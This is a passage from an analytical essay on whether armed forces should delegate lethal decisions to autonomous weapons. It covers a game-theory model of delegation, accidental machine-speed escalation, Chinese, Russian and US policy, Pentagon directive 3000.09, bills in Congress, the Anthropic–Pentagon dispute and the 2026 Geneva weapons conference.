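Officials seem to expect public objections to autonomous weapons. Reichberg, writing in the journal Existenz, found that a British government document on military AI mentioned "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" only once and preferred milder terms such as "Human-Machine Teaming". Reichberg suspects that the aim was to avoid a public argument, in which case public opinion changed the government's wording but not its policy.

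Allies can also restrain one another, but they don't agree on a standard. The Cove reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025 and that Australia was not among them. NATO's principles set a looser standard of appropriate judgment and clear human responsibility. An ally that wants to delegate decisions to machines can therefore usually find partners who will accept it.

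Cheap drones are a weaker reason to delegate decisions to machines than they seem. The Cipher Brief argues that vast numbers of them limit what a person can realistically authorise in time. In 2025 Ukraine allocated $2.8 billion for one-way attack drones, enough for up to 7 million at $400 each. If each drone took two hours of a pilot's time, 7,000 pilots working 2,000 hours a year could fly them all. But pilots become a bottleneck when a force wants to launch thousands of drones at once.

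Enthusiasts have also exaggerated the savings. In *Building a Future*, a 2017 essay in The Strategy Bridge, the Australian general Mick Ryan wrote that the price of one high-end helicopter might buy a million drones. He put the price of a good quadcopter at about $1,000, so the helicopter would have to cost about $1 billion.

Misses matter less when a weapon is cheap. If half of all $400 drones miss, each hit costs $800, which is still a low price for hitting a truck. But a drone that attacks the wrong people does harm that far outweighs the money saved, and this is more likely when the manufacturer cuts spending on cameras and testing.

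How much AI's unreliability holds an army back depends on what its officers believe about it. Horowitz says doubts about whether AI can be fully tested are a key obstacle to the US military's use of it in critical systems. He describes three stages of trust in a technology: hype, when people trust it too much; a trust gap, when it has improved but they still doubt it; and a final stage when trust matches performance. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals kept muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. Officers with that attitude today would keep requiring human approval after it had stopped helping, while officers in the hype stage would drop it too soon.

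### When does a rival's choice matter?

Governments often justify delegation by citing what their enemies might do. Robert Work said in 2016, while still in office, that the United States would not give machines lethal authority except in areas faster than human reactions, such as cyber and electronic warfare. According to Altmann and Sauer, he also conceded that this might change if a competitor were more willing to delegate such authority. In June 2026 British defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor. One of them told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

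There is little public evidence of how far rival states have gone in handing decisions to machines. A drone that chooses its own targets can look identical to one that a pilot controls, so a government that suspects a rival of delegating will find the suspicion hard to prove or disprove.

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate when a rival's choice should matter. Two equally strong states each decide whether to keep human approval or delegate. If only one delegates, it gains *a* and its rival loses *a*. Any state that delegates also loses *r*, because its weapons may fail or hit the wrong target. If both delegate, each loses a further *e* from escalation.

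If both states keep humans in command, each scores 0. If only one delegates, it scores *a* − *r* and its rival scores −*a*. If both delegate, their advantages cancel out and each scores −(*r* + *e*).

If a state's rival keeps humans in command, the state gains *a* − *r* by delegating, so delegating is worthwhile only if *a* is greater than *r*. If the rival delegates, the state loses *a* by keeping humans and *r* + *e* by delegating, so delegating is better only if *a* is greater than *r* + *e*. With *r* = 2 and *e* = 3, *a* must be greater than 2 in the first case and greater than 5 in the second.

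| Edge *a* | Score if only one delegates (delegator, rival) | Score if both delegate (each) | Best choice if the rival keeps humans | Best choice if the rival delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, −1 | −5 | Keep humans | Keep humans |
| 4 | +2, −4 | −5 | Delegate | Keep humans |
| 6 | +4, −6 | −5 | Delegate | Delegate |

When *a* is 1, neither state delegates, because the harm from unreliable weapons outweighs the gain. An army could face this situation when deciding whether to let software choose targets in a city full of civilians and its own troops.

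When *a* is 4, each state wants to delegate only if the other does not. If a state expects its rival to delegate, it does better to keep humans in command and lose 4 than to delegate too and lose 5. If the two must choose without knowing what the other will do, a state does better on average by delegating when it puts the chance that its rival will delegate below (*a* − *r*)/*e*, which is two-thirds. Two governments that each expected the other to hold back could therefore both delegate and each lose 5.

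When *a* is 6, each state delegates regardless of what the other does, and both score −5 instead of 0. A state that returned to human approval alone would do even worse, scoring −6. The bridge argument's claim about rivalry depends on war being like this case.

The model oddly implies that fear of a rival's machines never leads a state to use its own, because delegating is always worth less when the rival delegates too. This contradicts Work's reasoning that the United States would hold back unless another country went first. That reasoning makes sense if going first has a drawback that the model leaves out, such as a public outcry or a quarrel with allies.

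Suppose that price is 5 and *a* is 6. The first state to delegate scores 6 − 2 − 5 = −1, so it does better to wait. But once its rival has delegated, a state loses 6 by holding out and only 5 by following. Two states could therefore go on keeping humans in command or go on delegating, depending on what each believed about the other, so a false rumour about an enemy's weapons could do real harm.

The model also omits that real states differ in strength, face several rivals at once, can change their minds, and can delegate missile defence without delegating anything else. The scores leave out harm to civilians. Governments also have to guess all three quantities. With *a* = 1 and *r* = 2, delegating alone loses 1, but a government caught up in hype might estimate *r* at 0.5 and expect to gain 0.5.

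### Could machines escalate a war by accident?

The cost *e* mainly represents a war that starts or grows because machines react to each other faster than people can intervene. Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) examines how autonomous weapons' faster operation and reduced human control could affect arms races, deterrence and escalation. He stressed how uncertain any forecast must be, partly because outsiders can't see how a rival has programmed its weapons. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his warning that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose sooner as well as win sooner.

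Altmann and Sauer describe how fighting might start by accident. During a crisis, two swarms of armed drones wait close to each other. Each side's software must recognise an attack within a fraction of a second, then evade or fire back before it loses its own drones. One program mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or a faulty drone swerves towards the other side, and a swarm fires. The opposing software responds to what is now a real attack. The two countries are fighting before anyone at a headquarters understands what has happened. Nobody could have tested for this beforehand, because enemies don't test their systems against each other.

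Small overreactions can compound quickly. If each side answers every move with one that is 10% stronger, the fiftieth reply is 117 times as strong as the first move. At ten replies a second, reaching that point takes five seconds.

Civilian programs have already reacted to one another in ways nobody intended. In April 2011, the pricing software of two booksellers on Amazon raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million, but nobody bought it, so no harm was done. High-speed trading programs played an essential part in the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010. Circuit breakers stopped that fall by suspending trading, but two enemies have no such safeguard. False nuclear alarms during the Cold War ended safely because missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and people used that time to check whether the alarms were real.

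Fear could also cause escalation, even if nothing malfunctions. Horowitz argues that a government which expects AI to speed up conventional war may worry about losing before it can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then plan to launch on the first warning of an attack, or authorise lower commanders in advance to fire. Altmann and Sauer add that swarms could threaten an enemy's nuclear submarines, antennas and command posts. The possibility of such an attack would make both sides more nervous, even if it would probably fail. They also think swarms are hard to defend against, which favours whoever strikes first.

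Horowitz also gives the case against these fears. Much of the theory assumes that armed forces will deploy weapons that don't work properly and give up control of escalation, although they have strong reasons to avoid both. Nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, so a fast defeat would not necessarily make them panic. AI that detected a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. People also start fights by mistake when they are tired and frightened. He concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question.

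The comparison with markets is also weak because a trade takes effect as soon as a computer records it, while a drone has to fly to its target. At 100 km/h, a swarm needs six minutes to cover 10 kilometres, which is long enough for a telephone call. That delay disappears if the swarms are already within range of each other, or if the fighting is between computer networks.

Altmann and Sauer accept that their mechanism, in which autonomous weapons provoke each other into a wider fight, needs such weapons on both sides. The war in Ukraine comes closest to meeting that condition, and there is no public record of this happening there. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war and have used few such weapons, so the war is weak evidence about a crisis between countries at peace. The danger seems most credible where two autonomous forces are in close contact, and much less credible where one side's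 software defends a fixed place.

Horowitz expects a state's choices about automating its nuclear forces to depend on its confidence in its second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country with well-hidden submarines can wait for a person to check a warning, but one that fears losing its whole arsenal in minutes has more reason to automate. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples of the second kind.

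The Soviet Union built, or at least planned, a system of this kind, called Perimeter. According to most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to lower-ranking officers and send up rockets to relay the order. A person would still have made the final decision.

### China's debate about "intelligentized" war

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describes its modernisation as three overlapping phases, according to CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*: mechanisation, then "informatization", which uses information technology to improve command and precision strikes, and then "intelligentization", which adds AI. Iida (2022) found in *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* that PLA writers expect officers and AI to share command in an "intelligentized" war, each making up for what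 the other lacks.

Rong and Hu (2025) are unusually open about the dilemma of delegation in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article in the Chinese military's newspaper, the PLA Daily. Both work at China's National Defense University, and Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They ask whether artificial general intelligence, or AI on a par with humans, should have authority to fire weapons. They argue that it will deter an enemy much less without that authority, but that granting it means machines will decide whether people live or die. They also fear that AI will favour the attacker so strongly that striking first becomes the best defence.

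Rong and Hu conclude that AI must remain under human control. Their article is unusual, and its English translator found no follow-up in PLA writing, which has moved on to practical matters such as procurement.

Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles in the newspaper PLA Daily. The number stating that a human commander keeps the final decision over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share making this point went from just under 5% to about 6%. The usual reason given is that only a person can bear responsibility for war, which is a version of the liability argument. Lim counted keywords, so the figures measure what the PLA chooses to repeat, not what officers privately think.

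President Xi Jinping has been removing those commanders. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its joint staff. The commission normally has seven members and now has two: Xi and a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

Sam Bresnick and colleagues, whose study of thousands of procurement requests Lim discusses, think China's leaders don't fully trust the chain of command and may use AI to make up for a weak officer corps. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* predicts something similar if corruption in the senior ranks continues. It also lists political risk, bias and a lack of trustworthy data as obstacles to using AI. An AI that advised against an invasion Xi had ordered, for example, would be a political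 risk.

Lim thinks bad data could defeat the plan. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear in purges have a reason to exaggerate how ready their units are. Software trained on their reports would reproduce the exaggerations and make them look objective. Targeting programs that rely on cameras and sonar would suffer much less. So the purges do more damage to AI that could replace a distrusted general than to AI that could replace a gunner.

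China's leaders know about part of this problem, since disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". But Lim found no PLA Daily article that connected pressure on officers with the quality of military AI. This may only be because nobody can publish such criticism of Xi's campaign.

Other weaknesses are easier for the PLA to discuss. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles for *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* and found that many decision-makers were starting to recognise that AI could give enemies new vulnerabilities to exploit. FPRI (2025) suggests, for example, that jamming could cut a commander off from the software's advice, and that American forces could use tactics that were new to the software.

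### Russia, Ukraine, Israel and the United States

Russia's official position leaves more room for machine control than China's newspaper does. In a 2025 statement to the UN, Russia called human control an "important constraint" on weapons that use AI. It said either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" should be able to change what a weapon is doing or switch it off. That wording doesn't clearly require a person at the upper level.

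Russia has used AI more in weapons than in headquarters. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes target recognition and drone guidance as priorities because they bring immediate benefits and the war supplies plenty of data. Software to read documents and support senior staffs is still experimental, and Russian doctrine treats AI in command systems as support for human decisions. According to the Defense AI Observatory, Russia also sees AI across its forces as a way to make up for its conventional weakness.

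The war in Ukraine has pushed Russia both towards and away from autonomous weapons. European Security & Defence's *The State of Autonomy, AI & Robotics for Russia’s Ground Vehicles* (2023) found that heavy losses had led the army to favour weapons that people operate directly or by remote control. The defence ministry was still debating whether AI would eventually replace people or only help them. Three years later, a Russian drone that probably chose its own final target hit Zaporizhzhia.

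Ukraine is a democracy with allies to reassure, and it faces more of the pressures at once than any of the other four countries. Its tests in Crimea and its Octopus interceptors show how far necessity can lead a country to stretch its official policy of keeping people involved.

Israel has a small population and advanced technology, and at the UN talks in Geneva it joined the United States in defending the possible military benefits of autonomous weapons, according to Altmann and Sauer. Its officers reportedly checked Lavender's targets only briefly, and neither jamming nor a shortage of soldiers seems to have forced them to do so.

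The United States has the money to keep people involved in military decisions, and its 2022 nuclear policy promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is also investing in autonomy. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command will build and supply autonomous and robotic systems. The announcement did not change who approves an attack, but the officer's budget will depend on autonomy, which will make that officer a powerful advocate for using it.

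### Do centralised regimes have more reason to delegate, or less?

Horowitz suggests that an autocrat who wants to centralise force might hesitate to give any of it to machines. But autocrats also distrust their soldiers, who may refuse an order or join a coup, and many weaken their armies by promoting loyalists over capable officers. The pilots of a fighter squadron could turn their weapons on the regime, whereas a few loyalists in a central command post could run a squadron of robots. The same reasoning could tempt an autocrat to put fewer people between himself and a nuclear launch. Horowitz therefore suspects that autocracies may accept more risk than democracies, even if they seem more sceptical at first.

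Many autocrats also protect themselves by setting rival forces against each other, such as an army and a presidential guard. A single robotic force under central control would undo that arrangement. Horowitz notes that communist states such as China rely less on rival forces, so central control may appeal to them more.

His two arguments are compatible because operating a weapon is different from commanding a force. An autocrat has a strong reason to replace a pilot who might disobey with software, but little reason to let software decide whom to fight or when to stop. Perimeter fits this pattern because it left the last step to a person. According to Fox News, Samuel Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, thinks Perimeter's survival implies a preference for semi-automatic over fully automatic systems.

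An autocrat who replaced a thousand pilots with a program would still have to trust the engineers who maintain it, and one disloyal engineer might be able to do what once took a squadron of disloyal pilots. Altmann and Sauer point out that software is easy to copy and steal, so a foreign enemy might gain access to it as well. A ruler who fears coups could reasonably prefer several mediocre human armies to one excellent robotic army.

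On the evidence so far, being at war predicts delegation better than type of government does. Democratic Ukraine and autocratic Russia are both testing weapons that choose their own targets, while China, which has not fought a major war since 1979, mostly publishes writing about them. A comparison of so few countries can't rule out an effect of regime type. Regime type might affect delegation in headquarters later, if Xi leaves seats on the Central Military Commission empty and software takes over the absent generals' work.

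## What do national rules and international agreements require?

The United States adopted the first national policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, Horowitz writes, and revised it in 2023. No treaty yet deals specifically with these weapons, so national policy and the general laws of war determine what armed forces may do with them.

### What the Pentagon's directive demands

The central rule of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define which levels are appropriate, but its other requirements are more specific. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request instructions from the operator. Operators need clear controls for switching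 its functions on and off. The armed forces must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and again after changes.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt for tanks in a five-kilometre square for twenty minutes. The commander's choice of target type, place and time can count as the required human judgment, so nobody has to look at a particular tank before the drone attacks it. If the tanks have left, the drone is not allowed to follow them into the next village without new instructions.

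Horowitz reads the directive as requiring an informed human decision before the use of force. He points out that its drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop". Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", but American governments have consistently opposed it because it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

Pentagon officials often describe the policy differently. In June 2026 one told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to a report carried by NDTV. That may be true of current practice, but the directive doesn't require it. Horowitz thinks such statements make officers avoid weapons that the policy allows. They may also reassure voters about a safeguard that doesn't exist.

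Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before formal development begins. Before the weapon reaches the troops, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must agree again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. A substantial change to the software, the intended targets or the environment requires a new review, but research and prototypes do not require review.

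Applied to the weapons and software described so far, the rules work out roughly as follows.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | No | An operator supervises it, and it defends a crewed ship against incoming objects |
| Drone that follows a target its pilot has marked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Drone that searches an area and picks its own target | Yes | It is autonomous and does more than local defence |
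| Combat aircraft that chooses which bombers to attack | Yes | The same |
| Automatic gun that guards a base against people on foot | Yes | The exemption for local defence covers only attacks on objects |
| Maven, when it ranks targets for an officer | No, if the Pentagon does not class it as a weapon | The directive excludes systems that are not weapons |
| AI agent that attacks a computer network | No | The directive excludes cyber capabilities |

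The biggest gap is in the Maven row. Software that recommends a thousand targets a day can influence more deaths than a drone that picks one, but the directive concentrates on weapons like the drone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system. Officials would then have to test Maven together with its data and its users, which might have exposed the outdated files before the strike on Minab. It would be hard to decide where such a system ends, since almost every sensor and database in the armed forces feeds into it.

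It is also hard to tell how strict the reviews are. Horowitz describes them as a simple checklist built from existing rules. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said very little about which weapons it has reviewed, so outsiders don't know whether a review has ever stopped one.

### New doctrine in April, new orders in June

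In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine without announcing it. The doctrine foresees AI that starts actions while people monitor it, which would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". It also suggests that the speed of future war and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", which could eventually take people out of the loop.

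These passages are in a new chapter about the future of targeting, so they are a forecast and do not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas", and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision took several years and drew on exercises and wargames. The document is not classified, but the Pentagon has not published it. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so it is hard for outsiders to hold commanders to the current one.

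On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No public source confirms that the Pentagon met the deadline or shows what a new version would change, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so part of the new policy may stay secret.

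In the memorandum, the White House tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers, but also to make sure the technology is reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which a person on the loop could satisfy. It defines the chain of command as a succession "of individuals", which would seem to rule out giving a program a formal place in it. These definitions protect human command on paper but don't require anyone to approve each attack.

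A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks a hurried update would pose to American troops and their allies. He asked how Hegseth would limit those risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Patriot accidents of 2003 show why soldiers themselves benefit from slow, thorough tests. A yearly review could help the rules keep up with software that changes every few months, but it also gives officials a chance to weaken them each year.

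### The bills in Congress

A defense secretary can rewrite a directive without a vote in Congress, so the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defense bill, which it approved on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the draft as generally supportive of autonomous weapons, since it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) says the draft would essentially ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill would thus write this undefined phrase from the directive into law.

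The draft adds a second standard, "ultimate human responsibility", and borrows heavily from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that defines it. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) requires that a commander or operator be able to understand the situation in which the weapon works, supervise or stop the weapon, and make sure it complies with the law.

Kelly's bill has a large loophole. Its rules on supervising and stopping a weapon apply only "when appropriate given system design". A company that builds a drone to fly without a radio link could argue that its design makes supervision inappropriate, and the drone might then comply even though nobody could stop it. Some exception is necessary, because armed forces have long used missiles that nobody can recall. But this wording lets a weapon's design determine how much control people keep, when the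 law should set the level of control that designs must allow.

The parts of the bill about evidence are stronger. Weapons would have to keep records of how they selected targets and what their operators did. The Pentagon's chief tester would have to certify any weapon able to attack without supervision, after a team of experts had tried to jam and deceive it. The tester would also have to test the weapon again after each significant software update. Operators would have to take regular tests of their ability to identify targets by hand. The Pentagon would also collect reports of incidents, including cases in which software picked a target against the commander's intent but nobody fired. Such near misses could reveal a fault before it killed anyone.

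All this depends on having enough testers. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office by two-thirds. If a few overworked officials have to certify a long list of weapons, they could end up reviewing each one as hastily as the officer who spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target.

Other bills try more directly to hold a person responsible. The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* describes legislation, promoted by Senator Adam Schiff, that would require the Pentagon to designate an accountable commander for any engagement involving an AI-enabled autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. This requirement would be useful after a strike like the one on Zaporizhzhia, where investigators could study the drone's software but had no operator to question.

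In the House of Representatives, two Democrats and a Republican introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in July. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would subject every intentionally lethal use of such weapons to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", with an exemption for missile defence. Because of the word "or", oversight alone would be enough. For five years, commanders would also have to verify targets proposed by AI against a source that doesn't use AI. This might not have prevented the error at Minab, because the official database that listed the school as a military building was such a source. A rule requiring recent and independent evidence would be better.

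None of these proposals was law by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the House passed its own defense bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, while an attempt to open debate in the Senate failed. Liang describes the House version as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon. Committee staff are negotiating a compromise, and both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027. Democrats then take control of both chambers. Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee and co-wrote the bill on which it based its text, so the proposals have a good chance of returning even if they fail this year.

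### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While Congress debates limits, the Pentagon is setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command to spread the technology. Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026 and created a team, Project Agincourt, to plan it. Vincent obtained the team's timetable, dated 30 November, and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

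| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress about the command's powers, including powers to buy equipment |
| 7 January 2027 | Send President Trump a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

It is unclear how much of this Congress could block. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new command of this kind by statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. It adds that the Senate must confirm the four-star commander and that the command's special budget powers may need legislation. According to the Pentagon's memo, if Congress refuses, the secretary can delegate powers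 he already has.

The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The passages Vincent quotes do not mention human judgment, although the directive would still apply to whatever the command builds. Timing may be a bigger problem than the mission's wording. The Army wants to speed up fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. Kelly's bill would give the testing office 18 months to publish standards for the AI in such weapons. Even if Congress passed it this December, the standards might not appear until June 2028, after some of the weapons had reached units.

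### A supplier tries to set the limit

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried to restrict autonomous weapons by contract. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered companies supplying AI to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of it. Anthropic refused to drop the terms that excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March the Pentagon retaliated with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions, and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

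Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but said that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The company also wanted humans to make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon, so its dispute with Anthropic was about future weapons.

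NSPM-11 says that authority over the armed forces runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. In the government's view, a company that could disable or alter a military system in wartime would interrupt that chain. The memorandum therefore orders agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can make such changes without the government's knowledge and approval.

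This is a serious point, because a commander does not fully command a system that its supplier can withdraw at will. But the government's concern applies much more to a supplier switching off a product in the middle of a battle than to one refusing to sell it for a certain purpose. "Any lawful use" is also a loose limit when neither Congress nor a treaty has defined which autonomous weapons are unlawful. Anthropic's knowledge of where its models fail is valuable either way, and the Pentagon could use it in tests without letting the company decide policy.

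The courts have so far reached different conclusions on two parallel designations, which the government made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). In mid-November the appeals court's ruling still stood. These rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier and don't decide whether a machine may choose whom to kill.

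NSPM-11 turns the dispute into a general policy by directing agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's principles, with exceptions lasting up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A supplier's refusal can delay a weapon, but probably not for long if a competitor will accept the contract.

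Anthropic's limit also did not restrict most current military uses of AI, including the use of Claude within Maven. The company's terms were meant to preserve human approval, but they could not ensure that officers had time to think before giving it.

### Britain's requirement

In June 2026, British officials were considering dropping the country's requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor. This would bring British policy closer to the American directive, which has never contained such a rule.

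The requirement is a serious handicap only when forces must respond within seconds. Britain could therefore exempt the defence of ships and bases against missiles and drones, much as the American directive exempts such defences from senior review, and keep the requirement for attacks on people and buildings. Dropping it altogether would give up human approval in many cases where there is time for it.

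### What Trump and Xi agreed

On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi Jinping had reached an understanding on military AI in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. He added that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved".

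The first of these statements is much broader than the others. If it covers any military decision, it covers an interceptor's choice of which drone to hit. If the agreement covers only the launch of a major operation, both countries already comply. People ordered the attack on Iran, for example, and a government could still comply if it ordered an invasion and then let software choose every target. The word "involved" is also weak, because an officer who merely passed on a program's order would count as involved.

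No text settles which version the presidents meant. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a more general promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

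The understanding may still be useful, because officers and diplomats on both sides can quote it against a proposal to automate the decision to attack, and negotiators could build on it. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent had earlier met Vice Premier He Lifeng to set up a dialogue in which each country can notify the other of AI threats. A call through such a channel might stop a clash between drones from escalating, but only if the fighting were slow enough for people to intervene.

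### Commitments on nuclear weapons

The United States and China have made a clearer promise about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. An official Chinese summary included the same point, so both governments have put this commitment in writing, which neither has done for Bessent's.

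The commitment covers only the decision itself. Suppose a program wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president, trusting it, orders retaliation. The commitment would be kept, because a human made the decision, but millions of people might die because of a software error. The American promise of 2022 to keep a human in the loop is broader, because it also covers actions critical to "informing" the president's decisions. That wording appears to require a person to check the warning, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

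The Senate committee's draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. A president could still pick from a list of strikes that AI had drawn up.

### The Geneva conference

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that already restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states hold a review conference every five years. The latest opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November, several hours late.

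The states agreed to spend two years trying to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons. The chair, Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni, had proposed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol. He said some countries rejected the word "negotiate", according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that compares press reports of the conference. The instrument might not be legally binding. Any one country can block it, because the members must adopt it by consensus.

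News agencies described the conference's outcome in opposite ways. In *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), the Associated Press wrote that efforts to establish rules had "run aground". In *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), Agence France-Presse wrote that countries had agreed to open a path towards an international agreement. The Associated Press's description is closer to what governments have accepted so far, since the conference placed no new limit on any weapon. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called the result disappointing.

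About 100 states wanted to negotiate a binding ban on weapons that can kill without a human making the final decision to fire, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Russia held up the formal sessions by refusing to approve the agenda. The conference rejected another Russian demand, to sharply limit the speaking rights of the European Union and other observers. The United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. But diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegates had looked for a compromise, while Russia had deliberately wasted time.

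Reports differ on where France and Germany stood. Banner and Backbone notes that the Guardian put them among the arms producers that preferred a non-binding agreement, while NPR counted them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. A government could hold both positions at different stages of a negotiation.

The conference discussed what kind of talks to hold and left the content of the rules for later. Agreeing on the content will also be difficult. If a treaty required a person to make every final decision to fire, it would outlaw the Phalanx's automatic mode unless it exempted missile defence. But accepting any decision made before launch as human control would permit the drones that reportedly flew in "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar, since a person had chosen where and when to send them.

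States that want binding rules could also write a treaty among themselves, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. This would avoid the consensus rule, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did with the mine treaty. That treaty still stigmatized mines, but stigma might work less well against autonomy, because it is a software feature that nobody can see.

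### How could anyone check?

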